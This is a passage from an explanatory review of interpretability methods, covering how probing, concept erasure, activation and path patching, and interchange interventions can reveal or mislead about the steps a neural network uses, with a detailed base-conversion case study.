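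In another experiment, the network learned a² − b² modulo 113, which it could calculate by subtracting the squares or by multiplying a + b by a − b. Circuit, linear and nonlinear probes all decoded the squares with at least 99% accuracy and the sum and difference with at most 1%. Yet erasing the sum or the difference with LEACE lowered the network's accuracy from 100% to about 35%. This is probably because each has 113 possible values, so chance correlations in a finite sample can lead LEACE to remove up to 112 directions from activations with only 128 coordinates. Erasing a value that no probe can decode can therefore damage the network, so the first step of amnesic probing, checking that there is something to erase, matters even with a precise eraser.

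Circuit probing was also better at separating two tasks within one network. The first task depended on a modulo 29 and b modulo 31, and the second on a modulo 29 and c modulo 23. These are the accuracies, in per cent, after removing the value that only one task needs:

| Value removed | Method | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| b modulo 31 (first task only) | Deleting the circuit | 3.2 | 28.1 |
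| b modulo 31 (first task only) | LEACE | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| c modulo 23 (second task only) | Deleting the circuit | 48 | 4.8 |
| c modulo 23 (second task only) | LEACE | 3.7 | 4.5 |

LEACE destroyed performance on both tasks each time, while deleting a circuit preserved some performance on the other task. But at 28% and 48%, the other task was still badly damaged. The two circuits also overlapped almost completely in one of the block's weight matrices, so Lepori and colleagues deleted only the parts in the other matrix.

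Lepori and colleagues warn that circuit probing can support the claim that a network performs a computation but cannot yet rule one out. They found an attention circuit for subject–verb agreement in the language model GPT-2 Small, but none whose deletion clearly harmed agreement in the larger GPT-2 Medium, perhaps because several blocks perform the same computation.

Some later studies have looked for subnetworks by other methods. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) used subnetwork probing, an older method that trains its mask to make the remaining network produce the right labels, rather than to group a block's outputs by an intermediate value. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) first identified the circuits that mattered in a model that writes formulas to fit data, then probed components inside and outside them. Probes did somewhat better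 inside the circuits, but the difference was significant only for the logarithm operator. Probes also scored well outside the circuits, so a good score did little to identify the components that mattered.

### Sudoku rules that a probe can read

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) tested erasure on a network that solves puzzles over many steps. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model has 27 million parameters and repeatedly updates a high-level and a low-level internal state. In Sudoku, linear probes on the high-level state predicted whether a cell's current digit also appeared elsewhere in its row, column or box. Their accuracy rose from about 74% at the first step to 88% at the sixteenth. In mazes, a probe predicted with 96% accuracy whether the model's current solution was a valid path.

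Removing the probes' directions hardly affected the solutions, and removing random directions had a similar effect. Zeroing the whole high-level state at every step lowered Sudoku accuracy by 19.3 percentage points and the share of valid maze paths by 32.5 points. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the probes' directions have no special causal role.

This is convincing evidence about the directions themselves, but weaker evidence about whether the model keeps track of broken rules. Removing one direction may not erase a property that a probe could read along several. For dead ends in mazes, probes were 83.5% accurate, but the directions from different training runs were practically unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.02, so removing one would leave the others almost intact. A repeated digit is also easy to find again, because the high-level state still holds the digits, which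 a probe could read with 98.9% accuracy.

Rodrigues and Kang also tried removing features found by sparse autoencoders. Removing the 50 most active features lowered Sudoku accuracy by 3.6 points, and removing 50 random ones lowered it by 3.4. In a version of the model trained with more complete gradients, accuracy fell by 29.64 and 29.63 points. They take these results as a sign that the computation is spread across the whole state.

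A simpler explanation is that the experiment replaced the state with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction of it, whichever features were removed. In the Sudoku autoencoder examined, about 88% of the features were active less than 0.1% of the time, so a random 50 would include only a handful that were active more often. If removing the top 50 and removing a mostly inactive 50 do equal damage, much of that damage probably comes from the reconstruction. Comparing both with a reconstruction that keeps every feature would settle whether it does.

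### What the probe reads and what drives the answer

Sparse autoencoders were more informative in the truth-probe experiment by Tiwari and colleagues. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer changed more answers than removing features that mattered only to the probe. Only 2 of the 16 features most closely aligned with the probe were also among the 16 to which the answer was most sensitive. Removing the probe-only features mainly affected the probe, shifting its reading by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared features.

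However, removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of the answers. Amnesic probing would therefore have correctly given a clear positive result, since the direction does affect the answer. But it would not have shown that many of the features most aligned with that direction have little effect. The probe was still useful for choosing features when the researchers also considered how active each one was. Removing 16 features chosen this way changed 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 chosen by alignment alone.

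This experiment covered one layer of one model and did not involve arithmetic, but a probe for a carry could have the same weakness. The probe's direction could combine a carry the model has computed with some information about the two digits, and erasing that direction could hurt the model's performance by removing either one.

### What a result allows a researcher to conclude

If erasing a step leaves the output unchanged, the output does not depend on the linearly readable version of that step at that layer and position. Even this conclusion requires evidence that a new probe cannot read the step there on new examples. A researcher must also check whether later layers recover the step before concluding that the network does not use it at all. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* shows why this check matters even when behaviour barely changes. Removing a probe's direction for memorised text from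 the fourth layer of a small language model cut the signal from 0.643 to 0.161, but some of it had returned by the sixth layer. Erasing the step again at every layer would block such recovery, but would remove a little more of the inputs each time.

If erasure harms the output, the network depends on something in the erased directions, which may be the step, its inputs or another function of those inputs. It is useful to compare this with erasing a second function of the same inputs that is equally easy to decode but that the algorithm never needs, such as b² in the network that computes a² + b. If that does about as much damage, the first result is not evidence that the network uses the step.

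When erasing a step harms the output, the result is most informative if a linear probe could not decode that step from copies of the inputs, as with XOR or the remainder after division by 16. Erasing such a step after the network has computed it can leave the inputs nearly intact, so damage to the inputs is a much less likely explanation for the harm. A linear probe can largely decode a carry or a quotient from the digits, so erasing either one will usually damage the digits as well.

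## What does swapping activations between inputs show, and where does it mislead?

Erasing a step can make a network's output worse, but so can many kinds of damage. If we instead replace the step's value with a different one from another input, we can predict a particular new output, which damage alone rarely produces. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that correctly completes "The sum of 27 and 64 is" with 91. If the model adds the ones digits, carries a 1 and then adds the tens digits, replacing that carry with the 0 carried in 18 + 11 should make it answer 81. Since 18 + 11 is 29, the model can't get 81 by copying the other problem's answer.

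Replacing an activation also tends to keep the network closer to its normal states than erasing information from it does. Erasure may leave an activation that no real input produces, such as one representing a noun as neither singular nor plural, whereas a replacement comes from a real input. The replacement can still conflict with the network's other activations. Adding the digits 7 and 4 always produces a carry, so swapping in a "no carry" activation puts the model in a state that no addition problem produces.

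### Activation patching and path patching

The basic method is activation patching. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activation at some point in the network.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but put the saved activation in the same place.
3. Check whether the answer changes from Rome to Paris.

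If the answer switches, the saved activation contained enough information to switch it. That information could be the landmark's name, its city or the finished answer, and swapping the whole activation cannot distinguish between these. Researchers can narrow down the possibilities by choosing pairs of inputs for which each would lead to a different output, as in the carry example.

Path patching replaces a component's output along only one route through the network. Suppose component A outputs a number a, component B reads it and outputs b = 3a, and the network's answer is a + b. On one input a is 1, so the answer is 4. On another input a is 2. Putting that 2 into the first run has three possible results:

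| Where the 2 replaces the 1 | Answer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 2 + 6 = 8 | 4 |
| Only on the direct route to the answer | 2 + 3 = 5 | 1 |
| Only on the route through B | 1 + 6 = 7 | 3 |

*The Hydra Effect* calls these changes by their standard names, the total, direct and indirect effects. In a nonlinear network, the direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total. Transformers suit path patching because each component's input is a sum of earlier outputs, so a researcher can replace one term of that sum for one component and leave it unchanged for the others.

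### Testing a whole algorithm

An interchange intervention makes the same swap in a network and in an algorithm. The researcher picks two inputs, a base and a source, and runs the algorithm on the base with one variable set to its value for the source. The algorithm's output is the prediction for the network. The researcher then runs the network on the base, replacing the part of the activation that supposedly holds the variable with the same part from the source. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) defines interchange-intervention accuracy as the percentage of cases in which the network's output matches the prediction.

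This test can catch an error that erasure misses. Recall the network that stores two bits and simply adds them. Erasing x₁ AND x₂ halved its accuracy, although it never computes AND. Suppose a researcher thinks it does binary addition, in which AND is the carry:

x₁ + x₂ = (x₁ XOR x₂) + 2·(x₁ AND x₂).

These are four of the sixteen possible pairs, with the swap made along the direction that LEACE erased:

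| Base | Source | Algorithm's prediction | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 3 | 2 |
| (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |

Over all sixteen pairs, the accuracy is 50%. Leaving the network alone would score 62.5%, because AND has the same value in the base and the source in ten pairs, and for those the algorithm predicts no change. The swap is therefore evidence against the algorithm that the erasure seemed to support. Even an accuracy of 60% or 70% may mean little unless it is compared with the score for leaving the network alone.

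If the predictions match for every swap, the algorithm is called a causal abstraction of the network. More precisely, there must be a map from the network's states to the algorithm's variables under which corresponding interventions have corresponding effects. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes this theory as a common language for research on how networks work internally. In practice, researchers usually swap in only values that real inputs produce, which is a weaker test than trying every possible intervention.

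In the simplest version, each variable has its own set of neurons. But networks often spread a value over many neurons, so researchers use distributed alignment search to look for a suitable direction. The swap has the same form as Merin's clamp. For a single direction v of length 1, it is

h_new = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v.

Distributed alignment search adjusts the direction v by gradient descent, keeping the network's weights fixed, so that the network's outputs match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. To find several directions at once, it learns a rotation of the activation and swaps some of the rotated coordinates. Merin used directions that encode the value, but distributed alignment search chooses directions for their effect on the output, which later serves as the evidence.

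### A direction that opens a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues used a network that outputs its input x unchanged to show how such a search can go wrong. The network's hidden activation is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second coordinate plus the third. The first coordinate is disconnected, because it has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, because it would affect the output if it weren't always 0. Only the third carries x to the output.

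With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). They differ along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 only because their first coordinates differ, but swapping along this direction splits that difference of 4 equally between the first two coordinates. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which matches the source's output even though the swap didn't change the third coordinate, which carries x to the output.

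This can happen in a Transformer's feed-forward layers because many dimensions of their hidden activations don't affect the output. In GPT-2 Small, each of these layers has 3,072 hidden neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues tested the model on unfinished sentences that introduce two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed some milk to" should end with "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and that later heads use this signal to copy the other name.

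They used distributed alignment search to find a direction for the order of the names in two places, then swapped it between sentences with the names in opposite orders. The first column of results gives the share of the gap between the two names' scores that the swap removed. Above 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name:

| What they swapped | Score gap removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
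| Direction in layer 8's feed-forward part | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole feed-forward activation | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual-stream activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

(For the residual stream, "disconnected" means invisible to the queries of the three main heads that copy the name.)

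The feed-forward direction seemed to control nearly half of the model's preference, but swapping the whole feed-forward activation slightly strengthened the original preference. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a larger effect after replacing the feed-forward weights with random ones. The residual-stream direction passed the same checks. The researchers consider the residual stream safer for such searches because it carries everything earlier layers added at a position, so a signal cannot bypass the swap there.

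### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues called the feed-forward result an interpretability illusion. Wu and colleagues, several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, rejected the term. They argued that real representations usually overlap with disconnected directions, so removing the disconnected part can also weaken a faithful direction.

Wu and colleagues' example is the third coordinate of the small network, which does carry x. Removing the disconnected part of (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap with this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5. But the swap formula requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling this one to that length brings the result back to 5. The misleading direction, with its disconnected part removed, gives 2.6 without rescaling and 5 with it. The check therefore fails to single out the misleading direction in this network, with or without rescaling,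 so Wu and colleagues' broader point holds. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that the distinction is artificial here, because rotating the hidden layer can exchange the directions' roles. They argue that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix different components.

Wu and colleagues also interpret the 4.2% of switched answers as a failure to find anything. They point out that lowering one name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 can count as removing half of the score gap without changing any answer. This criticism of the measure is fair, but the gap in GPT-2 was much larger. The model favoured the right name by odds of about 33 to 1 on average, and removing 46.7% of the score gap would leave odds of roughly 6.5 to 1. Makelov and colleagues reasonably reply that several components contribute to the answer, so one that shifts the odds this much matters even if it rarely switches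 the answer by itself.

Wu and colleagues' reply is more convincing on the second task, recalling facts. For this task, Makelov and colleagues learned a separate direction for each pair of facts, such as the locations of two landmarks. A direction fitted to one pair only has to make the model return the other answer, so it hardly tests whether the model uses a particular algorithm. Wu and colleagues recommend fitting a direction on many pairs and testing it on separate ones, as Makelov and colleagues had done for the sentences about names.

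When Wu and colleagues repeated that experiment, they got almost the same accuracies, 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the feed-forward part, so the dispute is mostly about interpretation. The best evidence against the feed-forward direction is the whole-activation swap, which does not depend on how one divides a direction into parts. If the layer normally passed the order of the names to later layers, replacing its whole activation should have moved the answer towards the other name. The layer might contain two opposing signals that cancel out, but then it still would not normally pass on the order.

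### Joining two unrelated directions

Sutter, Yao and colleagues found that the problem does not require a disconnected direction. They proved that an invertible linear map can make interchange interventions succeed under three conditions:

1. One direction separates the inputs by the supposed variable, such as whether there is a carry.
2. Moving along another direction changes the output in the desired way.
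3. The two groups of inputs are far enough apart, compared with the spread within each group, for the map to push activations across the boundary in the second direction without disturbing swaps within a group.

The map can connect the two directions even if the model does not. The researchers call the result a parasite feature. They also proved a version for rotations under stricter conditions.

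To show that this happens in practice, they tried to align the language model Pythia-1b with an absurd grammar rule in which men take singular verbs and women take plural verbs. The model does not follow this rule, but they found a map under which swapping the subject's gender changed the verb's number.

The carry is a more worrying case, because it is a plausible step in addition. A search with rotations had failed to find a direction that controls the carry in Llama 3.1 8B. Sutter, Yao and colleagues allowed a further linear map on two of the rotated coordinates, and swaps then changed the tens digit as predicted. When they deleted those two dimensions at layer 20, the model still got 98.8% of two-digit additions right, compared with 99.1% normally and 99.12% after deleting random pairs of dimensions.

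The small loss is strong evidence that the model can add without those dimensions, but other parts might have compensated for them. The researchers could also link the carry direction to changes in the answer by amounts other than 10. No correct method of decimal addition uses a carry that way, so the map must have supplied the connection. These experiments cannot rule out that the model computes a carry and stores it nonlinearly.

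### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Allowing nonlinear maps might find such a carry, but it creates a bigger problem. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that satisfies five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
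3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to assign some to each of the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly mild for a language model that can do the task. Roughly, the theorem holds because the inputs can be identified from their activations. A sufficiently complicated invertible map can identify which inputs a swap has combined, compute the algorithm's answer, and produce an activation that makes the network give that answer. The map itself then carries out the algorithm, just as a powerful probe can compute the quantity it is supposed to read.

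The researchers tested this on completing a sentence with the right name, using Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm they tested for first determines whether the names follow the pattern "A and B … A gave to B" or "A and B … B gave to A", then chooses the name accordingly. With a nonlinear map, interchange-intervention accuracy was 100% even for models with random weights. The theorem does not cover those models because they cannot do the task, so the experiment shows that the problem extends beyond the theorem's conditions. With linear maps, accuracy came close to 100% only for the fully trained 410-million-parameter model.

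In another test, the nonlinear map had low accuracy on sentences that contained none of the names used to train it. These maps therefore need testing on new inputs and on untrained networks as much as probes do. Restricting the search to linear maps also helps, and may lose little. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a pretrained language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly. But the restriction is not enough on its own, because the parasite carry came from a linear map.

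### Redundancy and self-repair

Swaps can also miss values that a network uses. Suppose A and B both copy an input bit X, and the output is Y = A OR B. When X is 1, setting either A or B to 0 leaves Y at 1 because the other is still 1. A researcher who tests them one at a time would conclude that neither matters, although each is enough to produce the output. Y changes to 0 only when both are set to 0.

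Swapping does better here, but only in one direction. With a base of X = 0 and a source of X = 1, replacing A alone changes Y from 0 to 1. With the base and source reversed, replacing A doesn't change Y. If Y were A AND B, replacing A would change Y only in the second case. Researchers should therefore swap in both directions and report the results separately. Interchange-intervention accuracy for the hypothesis that Y follows A is 75% over the four possible pairs of base and source, and swapping A and B together raises it to 100%.

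*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and argues that it is common in neural networks. Several incompatible explanations of a network can then pass causal tests, because each may describe a sufficient pathway. The paper suggests more targeted interventions as a remedy.

Self-repair, in which later layers compensate for a disturbed one, is a less tidy form of redundancy. *The Hydra Effect* studied it in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. The researchers replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, then measured each layer's direct contribution to the original answer. In their examples, attention layer 20 contributed more after they replaced the output of an earlier attention layer, while the contributions of most other attention layers hardly changed. The negative contributions of some feed-forward layers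 also shrank.

For most prompts and layers, replacing a layer's output weakened the answer by less than the layer had directly contributed to it. The replacements came from other prompts, so this was a form of activation patching. Self-repair, in which later components compensate for a change, can therefore hide a value's effect in swaps as well as in erasures. Path patching can reduce this problem by keeping later components at their original values, but it then measures only the effect along the chosen path.

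Later layers may weaken the effect of a swap even when there is nothing to repair. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven language model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. In normal runs, the contributions of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. A swapped value could therefore lose some of its effect one layer later, even if the network uses it.

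## What happened when the probed steps of an arithmetic algorithm were tested causally?

Darade and Thorat used probes and swaps to test whether a Transformer follows the standard formula for base conversion, ⌊N/B^D⌋ mod B. Linear probes could decode every step of the formula. But when they tested the route by which the digit position D reaches the answer, they found that it carried D and none of the intermediate values.

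### The task and the networks

Given a prompt such as "N 700 B 16 D 1 O", the network must produce the digit at position 1 when 700 is written in base 16, which is 11. The numbers range from 0 to 999, the bases from 2 to 30, and the positions from 0 to one place beyond the number's leading digit, where the answer is 00. The network reads numbers one decimal digit at a time and writes every answer as two decimal digits, so it produces 11 in two steps.

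Darade and Thorat trained three networks from scratch, with different random seeds. Each has 10 layers, 12 attention heads per layer and 384 coordinates per activation. They presented every training problem in all six orders of N, B and D, so that the networks had to use the letter tags to distinguish the three. The tests used only the order N, B, D.

For each network, they set aside 100 numbers and 5 bases for validation, and another 100 numbers and 5 bases for testing. Each test problem combined a test number with a test base. Training included that number in other bases and that base with other numbers, but never the two together. On these new combinations, the three networks gave the exact answer 99.83% of the time on average.

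The networks therefore can't have relied on a table of number-base pairs. But the accuracy alone doesn't show that they divide. In base 16, the digit at position 1 stays the same for 16 consecutive numbers, and the networks had seen about 90% of all numbers in each test base. They could often have got a higher digit right by copying the answer for a neighbouring number.

### What the probes found

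The researchers fitted ordinary least-squares regressions to the activations at every layer and nearly every token position. For comparison, they fitted a linear regression to the three raw numbers N, B and D. These are the R² values:

| Value | Regression on N, B and D | Probe on the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Power, B^D | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Quotient, N/B^D, before or after rounding down | 0.50 | 0.96 |
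| Requested digit | 0.33 | 0.94 |

The locations of these values also fitted a staged calculation. Probes could read the power in early layers at the token that holds the digit of D, the quotients became clearer at that token in later layers, and the answer was readable in late layers at the output positions. From the probe results alone, a researcher could easily have concluded that the network raises B to the power D, divides N by the result and passes the quotient on to be reduced to a digit.

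Darade and Thorat also probed untrained copies of the networks, and some of the steps were already highly decodable there, far beyond what the regression on raw numbers could explain. They measured the contribution of training as

gain = 100 × (R²_trained − R²_untrained) / (1 − R²_untrained),

and set negative values to zero. This is Garg's share of headroom, with the untrained network as the floor and a ceiling of 1. The ceiling is right, since N, B and D determine every step exactly. But the measure can make small changes look large. If an untrained network scored 0.90 and the trained one 0.96, the gain would be 60%, and a rise from 0.98 to 1.00 would count as 100%. Setting negative values to zero also hides any step that training made harder to read.

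### How strong was the probe evidence?

The probe scores look less impressive given the data behind them. The weaknesses below are inferences from the published design, not results of new experiments.

For each network, the probes used the combined validation and test problems, which contain only ten bases. A base has between 4 and 10 possible positions in this task, so ten bases give between 40 and 58 combinations of B and D. Many of these share a value, because B⁰ is 1 for every base. The probe for B^D had to predict only a few dozen different numbers from activations with 384 coordinates. The five-fold cross-validation shuffled individual problems, so nearly every combination appeared in both the training and test folds, as in the earlier example of 87 combinations. Testing the probe on bases left out of its training would have prevented it from relying on memorized powers.

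The score of 1.00 for B^D is also weak evidence that the probe can recover the smaller powers. The powers range from 1 to 27,000, which is 30³, and R² depends mostly on the largest. Over the full range of problems, B^D has a standard deviation of roughly 2,800. A probe with an R² of 0.995, which rounds to 1.00, would have a typical error of about 200. Such a probe might be unable to tell 16 from 30, and confusing those two would ruin the calculation for the digit at position 1.

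The quotient has a similar problem. At position 0 the network doesn't need to divide, because B⁰ is 1 and the quotient is N itself. At all other positions the quotient is usually small. A rule that predicts N at position 0 and 22 everywhere else, without dividing anything, has an R² of about 0.97 over the full range of problems. With only ten bases, its R² would be between about 0.94 and nearly 1, depending on which ten the split selected. The published 0.96 is about what one would expect from an activation that contains N at position 0 and no information about the quotient at other positions.

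Even that rule requires the network to combine N with D, so the probe did find more than separate copies of the inputs. But the regression on raw numbers exaggerates the difference, because it fits the same drop in the quotient for every step in D. The quotient actually averages about 500 at position 0, 52 at position 1 and 11 at position 2. A regression on one-hot codes, the basis of Merin's copy ceiling, can fit a separate level for each position. Its R² for the quotient would be a little over 0.75, compared with 0.50 for the raw numbers.

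When no single baseline is clearly right, Garg recommends reporting several, each containing more information than the last. For the power B^D, these could be the raw numbers, then one-hot digits, then a separate label for every combination of B and D. The last would predict B^D perfectly, so the network's score of 1.00 could not exceed it. Reporting all three would show readers how much the conclusion depends on the baseline.

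The digit that the network outputs had the lowest probe R², at 0.94, although the network gets it right almost every time. This is probably because a regression needs the digits to lie in order along a line, while the network can output the right digit without that ordering. Comparing R² values across steps is therefore a poor way to judge which steps the network relies on.

### Blocking the route from D

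The causal tests focused on the token holding the digit of D, because the power and the quotients were readable there. In the test prompts, this token comes right before the output marker, so only the output positions can read from it. D can therefore affect the answer only through what those positions read from this token, and the same is true of any quotient the network calculates there.

Darade and Thorat first stopped the output positions from attending to D's token at some layers, while leaving all other attention connections open. Numbering the layers from 0 to 9, they got these accuracies:

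| Layers at which the output cannot read D's token | Exact answers |
|---|---|
| None | 99.83% |
| 0 and 1 | 73.08% |
| 4 to 9 | 99.75% |

The output thus uses information from D's token only before layer 4. This already counts against the staged algorithm, because the quotients at D's token became clearer only in later layers, and the token's contents from layer 4 onwards hardly affect the answer. At layer 0, the output can use only the token's embedding, which encodes the digit of D and its position in the prompt but nothing about N or B.

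The 73.08% shows only that the later layers cannot fully make up for the missing early reads of D's token. It doesn't measure how much the answer depends on D, since the output could still read that token from layer 2 onwards. Blocking removes D along with any power or quotient stored at its token, so it also can't show what the output reads from there.

### Swapping what the route carries

To find out what the route carries, Darade and Thorat replaced its contents with those from another problem. They call the problem the network is solving the "source" and the other problem the "donor". They replaced the key and value vectors of D's token with the donor's at every layer, but only where the output positions read them. The rest of the network continued to process the source.

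They used sources that the network normally answers correctly and gave each one three donors, which differed from it only in N, only in B or only in D. The donor's correct answer always differed from the source's. This design can separate several hypotheses. Suppose the source is N = 700, B = 16 and D = 1, with the answer 11. If the output finishes the calculation with whatever it receives from D's token, the hypotheses predict these answers:

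| Donor differs in | Route carries only D | Route carries B^D | Route carries the rounded quotient | Route carries the finished digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N (300 instead of 700) | 11 | 11 | 02 | 02 |
| B (10 instead of 16) | 11 | 06 | 06 | 00 |
| D (2 instead of 1) | 02 | 02 | 02 | 02 |

The two predictions of 06 come from combining the donor's step with the source's base. The donor's quotient is 700 / 10 = 70, and dividing 70 by the source's base of 16 leaves a remainder of 6, which is not the answer to either problem.

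Swapping in a donor with a different N or a different B left the answers unchanged. When the donor had a different D, the network gave the donor's answer in 99.84% of cases. Only the first of the four hypotheses fits all three results.

The success with D is the least informative of the three results, because replacing everything the output reads from D's token left the network with no access to the original D. The evidence against the staged algorithm comes from the N and B swaps, which left the answer unchanged. The N swap tests the quotients but not the power, which doesn't depend on N. The B swap tests both, except in problems with D = 0, where B^D is 1 for both bases. Only about a quarter of problems are exceptions of this kind, so they cannot explain why the answer stayed the same throughout.

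A null result can occur because the intervention was too weak, but this same intervention on the same route changed nearly every answer when the donor had a different D. It also swapped complete key and value vectors, so it did not rely on a learned direction that could miss the quotient or open a dormant pathway.

A smaller network with five layers behaved the same way. Its accuracy was 99.89%, but fell to 64.46% when it could not read D's token at layers 0 and 1. Donors with a different N or B never changed its answer, while donors with a different D changed it to the donor's answer in 99.87% of cases. When Darade and Thorat swapped D's keys and values at layer 1 alone, the network gave the donor's answer in 63.43% of cases and the source's in 21.42%. In the remaining 15%, it gave neither, perhaps because it received one value of D at layer 1 and another at the other layers.

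### Why a chain of effects can break

N affects the activations at D's token, and those activations affect the answer, but N does not affect the answer through them. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) explains how this can happen. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking caused the survival, but the boulder did not cause the survival, since the hiker would also have lived if it had never moved.

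In the base-conversion network, the explanation is probably simpler. D's token contains several kinds of information, and the output positions don't use the part that N changes. A researcher who found that N influences D's token, and separately that D's token influences the answer, could wrongly infer that N influences the answer through D's token. Testing the full path, as the N swap does, avoids this mistake.

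Darade and Thorat blocked and swapped routes instead of using amnesic probing, which would probably have led to the wrong conclusion. The quotient is usually large when D is 0 and small otherwise, so a direction that predicts the quotient also distinguishes D = 0 from the other positions. Erasing that direction at D's token would remove some of the information about D. The network would then make mistakes, and the quotient would seem necessary, much as b² did in the network that computes a² + b.

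### Separate routes to the output

The swaps tested only one route, so the network could still have combined N and B somewhere else in the prompt. To look for such places, Darade and Thorat searched for a small set of attention connections that could do the task. The search works backwards from the answer:

1. Choose an output position and one earlier position that it can attend to.
2. Block attention between the two at layer 0, then at layers 0 and 1, and so on, measuring accuracy on the validation problems each time.
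3. Keep the connection if accuracy first drops by more than 2 percentage points. Add later layers as long as they cause sufficiently large further drops.
4. When an earlier position is kept, search for the positions from which it needs to read, and continue in this way through the prompt.

They then blocked the connections that the search had not kept, and the network still got 93.40% of the test problems right. The kept connections carried N, B and D to the output along mostly separate routes. The three networks shared 17 connections, and the pattern was similar when the researchers changed the thresholds.

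In this reduced network, the token with the digit of D reads only from the letter tag before it, so the network can't calculate a quotient there unless the tag passes on N and B. The high accuracy is therefore further evidence that the network doesn't need a quotient at D's token.

However, the search tests one connection at a time, and Mueller points out that such tests systematically miss redundant causes. The search may therefore have discarded connections that can replace each other, which could explain some of the lost accuracy. Accordingly, Darade and Thorat describe their circuit as sufficient, but do not claim that it is the smallest possible or the only one.

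Redundancy also limits what can be inferred about the intact network from the reduced one, because a network might normally use a quotient from D's token and fall back on separate inputs only when it is missing. The swap gave the intact network a wrong quotient, and the output never changed to match it. If the network normally uses the quotient, it would have to detect the conflict and override the quotient every time. That is possible, but much less likely than the output reading only D from this token.

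### Combining inputs late in a language model

A pretrained language model can also do arithmetic with separate routes that meet at the end. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama-3-8B answers problems such as A + B + C without writing intermediate steps. It might calculate A + B at the token for B, then add C at a later token. They tested how much communication between tokens the model can lose before its answers change.

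For roughly the first half of the network, the researchers replaced each token's activation with its average over many problems that had the same token in the same place. This average keeps the token's own value and the general form of the problem but removes the values of the other numbers. They then let the last token attend to all the others for just two layers. In the remaining layers, it could attend only to itself and to the marker that starts every prompt. No other token ever had access to another number's value.

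With these restrictions, the model still solved 99.5% of the A + B + C problems that it normally got right. It can therefore do the whole calculation at the last token and does not need to compute A + B anywhere else. It also kept 99.5% of its correct answers on A − B − C, but only 31.2% on A − B + C, which the unrestricted model solved 29.6% of the time. On multiplication of two numbers, it kept 71.0%.

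Mamidanna and colleagues take this as a sign that the model doesn't build up the sum across token positions. Like the reduced base-conversion network, the restricted model shows only what is sufficient. The intact model could still calculate A + B earlier, or calculate it at the last token and then add C. But the experiment shows that the model doesn't need to have an intermediate sum ready before the inputs reach the last token.

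### What remains open

Darade and Thorat conclude only that the power and the quotients are not the main values that the routes they identified carry to the output. They do not claim that the network never uses the standard formula. Their paper's title, *Represented Is Not Computed*, can suggest a stronger claim because they use "computed" to mean causally used in forming the answer. In the usual sense, the network may well compute something close to B^D at D's token, even if the output never uses it.

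They suggest that these unused values may be a side effect of the combining at the output, because all positions share the same weights. Rofin and colleagues found evidence of this kind of spillover in their small Transformers. The high scores in the untrained networks suggest that random layers also contribute.

The training data may also have favoured late combination, though this is another inference from the design. The network can't use later tokens when it processes a token, and D's token comes after both N and B in only two of the six orders used in training. In the other four, the network can't calculate the quotient there. The output marker always comes last, so it is the only place where one method works for every order. A network trained only on the order N, B, D would have more opportunity to calculate the quotient at D's token, but the study doesn't establish whether it would.

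The largest open question is how the output positions turn N, B and D into an answer. Darade and Thorat did not analyze this part of the network. It might calculate B^D, divide, round down and take the remainder, all at the output marker. It might instead use a remainder-first method, or many partial rules that each cover some numbers and bases. When the answer has two digits, the network has to choose the first character before it writes the second. For an answer of 11, the output marker must already indicate that the digit is between 10 and 19. The next position could reuse that work or repeat the calculation.

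The same kind of swap could help to settle this if a researcher first finds where the output positions might store a quotient. For N = 700, B = 16 and D = 1, the quotient is 43, and the researcher would replace it with 70, the quotient for the same N and D in base 10. If the network takes the remainder of a stored quotient, it should then answer 06. It would answer 00 if the swap replaced a finished answer instead, and 11, as before, if it doesn't use the stored quotient.

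## In which other tasks have probed steps passed or failed causal tests?

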